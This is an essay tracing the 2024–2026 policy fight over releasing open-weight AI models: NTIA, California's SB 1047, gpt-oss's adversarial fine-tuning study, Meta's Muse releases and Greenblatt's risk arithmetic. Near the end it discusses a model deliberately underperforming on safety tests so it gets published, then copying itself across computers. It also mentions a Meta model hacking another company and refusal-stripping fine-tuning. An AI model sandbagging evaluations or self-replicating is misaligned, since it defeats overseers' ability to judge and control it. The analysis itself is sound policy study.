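Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, while Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, thought open language models had recently needed only eight to ten months to match a leading closed one. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Hugging Face (2024) wrote that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy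 might lengthen the lag.

In its comment, MIRI roughly estimated that open models would take two years to match the closed systems of March 2024. Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model within four months of that comment. Zuckerberg ranked it with the best closed models, and even if he exaggerated somewhat, MIRI had overestimated how long open models would take to catch up. The government took nine months after Biden's order to produce NTIA's report, which contained advice but no rules.

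The plan had other weaknesses. Tests of a closed model can miss abilities, as MIRI had argued, and fine-tuning can give an open model abilities the closed one never showed. An American rule wouldn't bind a developer in another country. NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also didn't examine in detail whether existing law would let officials block a release.

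NTIA's answer is still better than the objection suggests. It doesn't require anyone to wait for a disaster, and restricting every open model because a later one might be dangerous would be wasteful. But the policy depends on how quickly the government can act. It needed skilled testers, thresholds agreed in advance and a legal power that officials could use within months, most of which didn't exist in July 2024.

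### What happened after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. There was no rule on open weights to repeal, because NTIA could only give advice, as the Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) had noted before the report came out. But the monitoring plan lost a source of information, because the order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. NTIA had counted that requirement as a significant step towards better evidence.

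Some of the testing NTIA had expected continued. It had expected the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on voluntary agreements with companies, threats to national security and the abilities of foreign AI. That September the centre published a comparison of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models, most of them closed. The comparison was similar to the tracking of open and closed models that NTIA had recommended, but its new purpose was to measure America's lead over China.

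By then, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models, had moved government policy from NTIA's second option towards its third. Neither the plan nor the renamed centre adopted the thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA had proposed. Officials could still discover that a closed model had a dangerous ability, but they had no agreed threshold for acting before open models caught up.

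## California's SB 1047 and its rules for open models, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, the same month that NTIA asked for comments. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, open or closed, to test them and take precautions against disasters such as a biological attack. It would not have banned open weights, but it would have made developers partly responsible for other people's copies of their models, even though developers can't control those copies.

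### The case for two camps

The dispute over SB 1047 looked more like a fight between two sides than any earlier dispute over weights. Wiener compared the sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the bill's three sponsors. Its head, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, saw an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence in the coming years, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Safety organisations such as Redwood Research registered their support. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI,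 and both have warned that it could cause human extinction.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Meta opposed SB 1047. So did the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 company founders, who warned in a letter that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech" (The Markup, 2024). Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, predicted that the bill would leave open-source AI research in the US "completely crushed". The newsletter From the New World, which ran events for "AI Bloomers", alleged that the bill was intended to destroy open-source AI.

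Some supporters of the bill accepted that it might prevent releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. So people who feared catastrophe wanted the state to be able to block a release, while people who wanted AI to advance quickly opposed giving it that power. The dispute also had practical stakes, since the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. This is hard to reconcile with Torres and Gebru's view that the quarrel between the two groups is shallow.

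### How the text changed

Much of the argument was about the bill's text, which changed between February and August. The first version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the version both houses passed at the end of August was its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

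| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations, or similar performance | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that cost over $100 million |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and altered versions on computers held by "a person" | Only models and copies that a developer controls |
| Developer responsible for a fine-tuned version | The original developer, however extensive the fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tunes it, if that takes at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and costs over $10 million |
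| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of a disaster | The same |

The February performance test would have covered more models every year, because developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computing. In June Wiener replaced it with the $100 million minimum, which would exempt larger training runs as computing prices fell. Understanding AI put the price of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at roughly $100 million in 2024. If the price then halved twice, $100 million would buy 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and a developer could use four times the threshold amount of computing without coming under the law. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar amounts. The computing threshold was the same as in Biden's order, so the largest Llama 3.1 model fell below it.

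### The "kill switch"

Opponents' best-known complaint was that developers would have to build a kill switch into every model. The February text required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down, including all copies and altered versions on any computer in the custody or control of "a person". The bill defined a person as any individual or organisation, so a cautious lawyer could read the requirement as including copies downloaded to a stranger's laptop, which the developer could not shut down. On that reading, a developer could publish the weights of a covered model only if the model qualified for an exemption.

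SB 1047 originally exempted a model if its developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it had dangerous abilities, even after others modified it. A model weaker than one already exempt also qualified, which might have suited open developers, since their models usually trailed the leading ones. But developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and in June an Assembly committee removed the exemption instead of fixing it.

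Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote on 1 July that the shutdown duty was only ever meant for models in the developer's control. That may have been the intention, but the bill's February wording didn't make it clear, and the April amendments didn't change that wording. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had limited the duty to cover copies and altered versions only if they were "controlled by a developer". It explained that a company could put the shutdown switch in the hardware that runs a model without changing the model itself.

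In a reply on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the new limit applied only to the covered model's "derivatives", not to the model itself. But the same text classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were probably exempt already. The final version removed the doubt by applying the limit to the original model too.

The complaint outlived the wording that had justified it. On 6 August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would "stifle our open-source community", partly because of the kill switch, in an article quoted by CalChamber (2024), the chamber's newsletter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, answered that the requirement no longer reached open models once they had left the developer's hands. The law professor Mark Lemley was still saying after the amendments that open developers couldn't make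 sure an "off switch" worked, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

### Responsibility for other people's versions

The objection about altered copies was much stronger. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and publishes the weights. Another company then spends $40 million fine-tuning it, and an amateur spends $200 removing its refusals. Under the February text, the first company would have had to take reasonable steps to stop people from using either altered version to cause a disaster. Under the final text, the second company would have become the responsible developer of its own version, because $40 million bought about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations at 2024 prices. The amateur would not have become a developer under either text.

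Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to write that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The firm was correct that the fine-tuning threshold in the June text had no minimum cost. The final text added a minimum of $10 million.

Responsibility for a fine-tuned model would pass from the original developer to the person doing the fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning used nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of versions just below that threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000, one 65-millionth as many. The committee's answer was to let regulators revise the threshold later.

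The final text's clause on fine-tuned copies also mentions only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, so it seems to leave out the amateur's $200 version. This looks like a drafting mistake. It would not have helped the first company much, because the company would still have had to test whether people could make its model dangerous after training, and the bill's definition of such changes included removing safeguards.

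### Would it have ended open release?

The final bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The rule was the same for open and closed models but harder to meet for open ones, because a company publishing weights would have to show that the model was safe enough even after someone had removed its refusals.

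Understanding AI concluded that for a strong enough model, the only way to comply might be not to publish it. It was also unclear whether a company could defend a release by arguing that the model helped defenders more than attackers. Given that uncertainty, a large company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing. In June, Meta told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required tests for which no accepted standards existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

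In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised a16z for claiming that SB 1047 would make developers prove their models couldn't possibly be used for harm. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty. Later amendments lowered the standard to "reasonable care".

The final bill also included a version of the marginal risk test. It didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have broken the law just because its model repeated a textbook. The state could fine a developer only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop.

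The charge that SB 1047 would end open release was false for every open model that existed in 2024. It had some basis in the February text, which might have barred the release of any covered model that didn't qualify for the exemption. The final text would have blocked the release of very large models that could help cause a disaster, and would probably have discouraged the release of some harmless ones whose developers couldn't be sure they were safe. Wiener was right to deny that the bill banned open release, but he said too little about the releases it might deter.

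### Opponents who shared the bill's aims

People who believed AI could cause a catastrophe generally supported SB 1047, but opposition to the bill was a weak indicator of accelerationism. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible AI development and wanted changes so that the bill wouldn't harm open source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was listed in June as supporting the bill if lawmakers amended it. Democrats on the US House science committee opposed it partly because AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", a description many safety advocates would agree with. The committee's Democrats concluded that the tests and standards the bill relied on weren't ready, whereas its supporters thought waiting for them was too dangerous.

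The companies' commercial interests didn't split neatly between open and closed models either. Meta's opposition suited its business. Google, which kept its leading models closed, also objected, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. Restrictions on open rivals would have helped Google and OpenAI, but the bill would also have regulated their own models, which probably mattered more to them. Their positions weaken Andreessen's suspicion that companies with closed models want regulation to shut out competitors, at least for this bill.

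Anthropic also sold closed models, and it is the company most closely associated with fears of catastrophe. At first it offered to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. Its view changed with the text, as the issue-specific reading predicts, though it had requested the changes itself and would have had to comply with them.

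Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training powerful models, wrote on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. He had also sued OpenAI over its becoming less open, and his own company, xAI, had published the weights of its model Grok-1 that March. He had business reasons for attacking OpenAI, but a law on large models would have applied to xAI too. As Musk did, someone could publish weights, fear catastrophe and want the state to regulate the largest models.

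Wiener likewise said he strongly supported open-source AI. In an earlier open letter, Wiener (2024) said he had rejected proposals for state licences and for automatic liability when a model causes damage. A person's view of SB 1047 therefore did not reliably predict their view of open weights. Wiener and Musk supported both the bill and open weights, while OpenAI and Google opposed the bill and kept their best models closed.

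Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it too broad, asked for rules aimed at AI used in high-risk settings, and announced a task force led by Li to propose them, as Fortune (2024) reported. Because of the veto, no court had to decide how much care a developer owes when other people can alter its model.

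## OpenAI releases weights and Meta pulls back, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 did about as well as o1, a similar model that OpenAI offered only as a closed service. A week later, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) called the irony "brutal" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

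Before DeepSeek released R1, an American company could argue that keeping a model at that level closed kept its abilities out of the wrong hands. After the release, anyone could download a model with similar abilities from DeepSeek, which no American rule on weights would have bound. There was still a case for withholding stronger models, but keeping a model at R1's level closed mainly gave customers a reason to go elsewhere.

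### Altman and Amodei respond

On 31 January, during a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would publish weights. Altman replied that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune used the phrase in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The full reply, which Willison (2025) reproduced, was more guarded. Altman said that this was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that the matter wasn't the company's highest priority.

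Altman wrote in the same session that OpenAI would make better models than DeepSeek's but would "maintain less of a lead" than before, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason for OpenAI's new interest in open models. Business customers wanted models they could adapt and inspect, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as rivals caught up.

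Altman didn't have to change his mind about catastrophe to do this. In 2023 he had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he didn't withdraw it. OpenAI had also told NTIA in 2024 that the best American AI industry would include open models, and the change was that it now planned to make one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek with an essay calling for stronger American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He thought DeepSeek's low costs roughly fitted a trend that was already making AI cheaper everywhere. The most powerful future models would still need enormous numbers of chips, he argued, so limiting the supply could determine whether China was able to build them.

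Amodei's remedy, chip controls, had little to do with open weights, because the controls make it harder to train a model whether or not the developer later publishes it. They also suited Anthropic, which had to compete with a company that gave its models away. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei also complained that DeepSeek's model would generate information about biological weapons, but a closed model can lack safeguards against that too.

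### The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Its main argument is that open models could become global standards if businesses and universities around the world build on them, so the administration wanted those models to be American. FedScoop quotes the plan's call for "leading open models founded on American values" and its claim that such models have "geostrategic" value.

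The plan left the decision to publish weights to the developer. It proposed modest measures, such as making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It also told NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. In 2024 NTIA had advised the government not to restrict open models but to watch for dangers that might justify restrictions. The White House now wanted the government to help open models spread.

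Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the plan's support for open models a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle-sized powers such as Britain. The support was unexpected partly because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported. The White House cited competition with China as a reason to publish weights, although Vinod Khosla had cited it a year earlier as a reason to keep them private.

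The two arguments can both be right if they concern different models. A free model somewhat behind the best can win users abroad while Chinese laboratories learn little from it, but publishing the best model could save those laboratories years of work. The plan didn't distinguish between the two kinds of model. It called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so the administration was encouraging American companies to give models away while trying to keep China from getting the hardware to train its own. The administration had wanted faster AI development from the start, and DeepSeek gave it a new reason to want some of that development to be open.

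### gpt-oss and the worst-case study

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To estimate the danger before release, OpenAI tried to make its own model as dangerous as it could, much as it had recommended in its comment to NTIA. Other developers had usually measured how often a model refused harmful requests, which shows little about how dangerous an altered copy would be.

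OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety rules, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

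OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Its researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing and lost none of its general ability. They also trained it on specialist material and web browsing for biology, and on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions for cybersecurity.

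The biology training worked, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered model was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On separate tests by SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

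Training for cybersecurity barely helped. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially, which contributed to its decision to release the weights.

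When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it fine-tuned its own model for harm but tested the Chinese models without such training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. The researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, which may have made gpt-oss look safer, since a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

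OpenAI had also cut some biological material in the training data by about half. It found no sign that this had weakened the model's knowledge of biology. That seems to conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* experiment published the same month, but that experiment filtered the material out, and a model can learn a great deal from the half that OpenAI kept.

The study largely follows the marginal risk approach, but OpenAI warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, since small increases add up over several releases. OpenAI expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third danger its rules cover, because it judged the model to be far from that level there. The study therefore has little bearing on loss of control.

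METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR said the approval process hadn't changed its conclusions, though OpenAI made it remove a reference to a confidential draft. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted.

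METR's most serious remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. Readers could therefore see how the altered gpt-oss compared with o3 but couldn't check whether o3 belonged below High. o3's classification matters because SecureBio's tests found the two models about equal.

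METR wasn't asked whether gpt-oss should be released, or what might happen if someone with more resources modified it. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the retrained version. The start-up would not intend harm, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested, and anyone could download it.

### Meta closes its models and reopens some

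A week after the Action Plan, and six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta might stop publishing weights. But the new essay came a year after one in which he praised open-source AI, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took it as a sign that Meta might be about to scale back its open-source releases.

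Meta had meanwhile been rebuilding its AI division. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer. The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with its weights closed. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was even more restricted than rivals' closed models, because at first only selected partners could build on it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Its shares rose 6 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

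The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta pulled back to protect its technical innovations while it tried to catch up with rivals, a motive that doesn't depend on believing open models could cause a catastrophe. In July, its updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard (Fortune, 2026).

On 10 August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a new model trained by distillation from the much larger Muse Spark. It had 30 billion weights, ran on a home computer with one graphics card, and came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to release an open version of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and to let its independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met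 them.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. He objected to the "doom" in how many AI developers talk and to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. Wider access to models might prevent a monopoly, but it wouldn't obviously prevent an accident like that.

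Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". In 2023, Meta had forbidden anyone to use Llama 2's output to improve a rival language model. It had one of the best open models to protect then, but by 2026 it could learn more from its competitors than they could from it.

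The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explained that the model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at a time. Stored at 8 bits each, the weights take 816 gigabytes, so they fit in the combined memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers. Such machines are expensive, but a small business could buy them.

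Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence than Glimmer. The licence limits commercial use, though Meta said many developers could use the model for free. Meta gave the model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. It published detailed results in a model card and promised to publish the full evaluation report later.

### Competition as an explanation

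Commercial position explains OpenAI's move to open weights fairly well, but not Meta's changes of policy. In theory, companies in the lead keep their weights private, while those behind publish theirs to win users. OpenAI turned to open weights after losing part of its lead. Meta, however, was behind both when it closed Muse Spark in April 2026 and when it returned to open release in August. The Next Web explained the closed model as an attempt to catch up, while Fortune (2026) explained the open ones as a way to stand out from rivals and win support from users and the government. Both explanations are plausible, but if being behind led Meta to both choices, it can't predict which one Meta would make.

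These decisions seem to depend more on what a company would lose by publishing a particular model. OpenAI gave away a model weaker than its best products when customers could already download similar ones from China. It had been treating one of those products, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology since July 2025. The company therefore sold access to a more dangerous model and gave away a safer one, which fit both its safety rules and its business interests. Meta didn't depend on selling access, so it had less to lose by publishing a larger model than OpenAI had. This doesn't explain why Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed when it was hardly selling access to it. The Next Web's suggestion that Meta was protecting technical secrets seems more likely in that case.

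Beliefs about catastrophe explain the timing even less well. Zuckerberg opposed central control of superintelligence in July 2025 and again in August 2026, yet Meta closed its main model in between. Altman took the risk of extinction seriously before and after OpenAI began publishing weights again.

A company's beliefs about AI risk may still limit what it publishes. OpenAI and Meta each said their open models had passed the company's own safety tests, and neither knowingly published one that failed. But outsiders cannot tell how strict those limits are while OpenAI keeps its thresholds secret, and neither company has yet had to give up a release it badly wanted. Anthropic kept its models closed throughout, which was consistent with both its safety concerns and its commercial interests.

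The issue-specific reading fits this period better than the idea of two camps. It predicted that objections to a release would fade once equally capable models were freely available, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with such models as part of its release decision. By July 2026 OpenAI was willing to sign a public letter supporting open weights, but it still kept its strongest models closed.

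## Safety researchers for and against opposing release

Researchers who fear losing control of AI do not always oppose open weights. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had supported SB 1047, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), he estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year. He nevertheless advised people whose main concern was loss of control not to campaign against releasing such models.

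Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. It was mainly worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt thought that other companies had such models or soon would, partly because several models were outscoring expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. He thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3 was already that capable. Two months later OpenAI published gpt-oss, which people could fine-tune to about o3's level in biology. So Greenblatt may have been writing about a decision that companies were already making.

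### The estimate of 100,000 deaths

The figure is an average over possible futures. In most years the models would cause few deaths or none, and in a rare year they would help someone start a pandemic that kills millions. Greenblatt was comparing this with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have strong safeguards.

Greenblatt's typical bad case was COVID, which he says killed around 30 million people. If pandemics of that size caused all 100,000 deaths a year, open models would have to raise the yearly chance of one by about 0.33 percentage points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. He wrote that the increase would be "somewhat more than 0.1%", but exactly 0.1 percentage points would give only 30,000 deaths a year. He may have been rounding loosely, and he may also have been counting pandemics worse than COVID, since he stressed that a few extreme events account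 for much of the danger.

The estimate depends mostly on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows, so a threefold discrepancy hardly matters. Greenblatt also feared that one widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings.

Greenblatt believed that experts had reached similar figures. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he also posted *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths. Greenblatt replied that formal models based on expert surveys existed but that he didn't think they were public yet. Outsiders therefore can't check his figure against them, a problem that had also come up in the argument over the Llama 2 experiment.

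The same commenter noted that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of humanity each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be about 2.36 million people at the 2025 population of 8.23 billion. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4 percent. The commenter had little idea whether that was too high or too low.

Greenblatt also estimated the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. To offset that cost, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 percent compared with offering the same model as a closed service. Greenblatt doubted that it would. He therefore thought that publishing models this capable would do more harm than good if the only benefits were the usual ones of cheaper products, privacy and competition.

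### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

The effect on later AI changed Greenblatt's conclusion. He expects most deaths from AI to come from systems that can do all human intellectual work, so even a small effect on that danger could matter more than a pandemic. He thought open models would reduce the danger by letting safety researchers outside the big companies fine-tune a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. Open models also show the public and politicians what AI can do. He thought this awareness would help against a takeover by AI and make it harder for a group of people to seize power using AI.

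He acknowledged that open models also add to the danger, because they help outsiders make AI more capable. He thought openness probably still reduced the danger on balance, and by enough to outweigh the deaths, but he didn't try to measure the reduction.

Greenblatt expects about 20 percent of humanity, or 1.65 billion of the world's 8.23 billion people, to die from AI takeover and other causes linked to later AI. He did not calculate how much publishing the models would have to reduce that toll to offset the deaths it caused, but the reduction could be small. One year's 100,000 deaths are about one in 16,500 of the deaths he expects, so publication would offset them if it lowered the expected toll from 20 percent of humanity to 19.9988 percent. Offsetting five years of such deaths would require lowering it to about 19.994 percent.

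This calculation shows how large a benefit would be enough to justify open release, but gives no reason to believe that release would have that benefit. If release raised the later toll by one part in 16,500, it would double the year's toll. Nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether openness makes a takeover more or less likely. Someone could also use the same arithmetic to excuse almost any harmful act they believed would help AI safety a little. Greenblatt seems to have shared some of these doubts. He described release as a large "tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and said he wouldn't campaign for it either.

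The calculation also depends on how pessimistic a person is. Someone who expects later AI to kill 0.1 percent of humanity, or about 8 million people, would have to believe that open release would cut that toll by more than 1 percent to offset a single year's deaths, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt said that if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks reasonably well, he probably wouldn't accept the deaths from open release. His fear of a takeover therefore makes him more tolerant of open weights, whereas people who divide the debate into safety advocates and accelerationists would expect it to make him less tolerant.

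His other reason was political, since open models are popular in several influential groups and a campaign against them would make enemies over something he thought did more good than harm. He defined campaigning as lobbying, writing opinion pieces or organising staff at AI companies, and he didn't mind people simply saying that a release was too dangerous. He also wanted people to hold companies to their promises. If a company published a model this capable after saying it wouldn't, he thought critics should attack it for breaking its word or running careless tests. He thought a company that wanted to weaken its promise should openly make the case and discuss the deaths.

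He wanted developers to take precautions when they published weights. They should leave virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a half or two-thirds. They should also push for better checks on orders and customers at companies that make DNA to order. He thought such checks could remove most of the danger at this stage, though they would help less once AI could help invent new weapons.

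### What would change his mind

Greenblatt would probably turn against open release once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. Openly releasing a model with either ability would make loss of control more likely, which is the danger he hoped openness would reduce. He was less sure about a model that could speed up research into new biological weapons, but thought releasing it would probably be bad too. A release could also be harmful, whatever the model's abilities, if it revealed important training methods that competitors didn't know.

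Even then he wasn't sure campaigning would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments wouldn't want to publish such models anyway. That guess is a weak point in the argument, as he admitted that a developer might underestimate its model and that a company could still profit by giving a very strong model away, which is roughly how Zuckerberg explained Llama. If the guess is wrong, the people who relied on it will have little time to organise a campaign.

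Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had wanted to set a precedent early for this reason. Greenblatt thought that meant starting a large fight, for a doubtful gain, over releases that campaigners might not believe were harmful. One commenter answered that some people should call these releases a terrible idea in advance so that others would believe them after something went wrong. Richard Ngo, in contrast, had feared that the protest at Meta's office would discredit later warnings by calling harmless models dangerous. The commenter and Ngo could both be right, because Ngo was discussing models he thought were harmless, while Greenblatt was discussing models that would kill people.

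### Objections to the argument

One LessWrong commenter wrote that safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models and keep large ones closed with very little loss to safety research. Small models develop dangerous capabilities later than large ones, and their developers can more easily remove biology from the training data because customers who want the best model don't use them.

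Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, that models of this size could come close to the best, and that better tools would make large models more useful. He admitted that further open models might not matter much for safety. The objection seems strong, because the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, published two months later, used models with only 6.9 billion weights and was some of the most useful work on open-weight safety that year. Greenblatt had also conceded that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

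Others disputed the number of deaths, some thinking it too high and some too low. One pointed out that terrorists could already do enormous damage with cheap methods and mostly don't, which suggests that few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but he was talking about a fraction of a percent a year, and a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for that. Another commenter thought 0.1 percent was too low. A third worried about states such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model from scratch but might take an open one and train it further for weapons or other purposes.

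The objection that bears most directly on loss of control was that a model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests so that the developer would think it harmless and publish it. It could then spread from computer to computer. The commenter thought this was the main way open release at the current level could lead to extinction. Greenblatt's plan to oppose open release only above certain levels of ability depends on knowing when a model has reached them, so a model that hides its abilities would defeat the plan.

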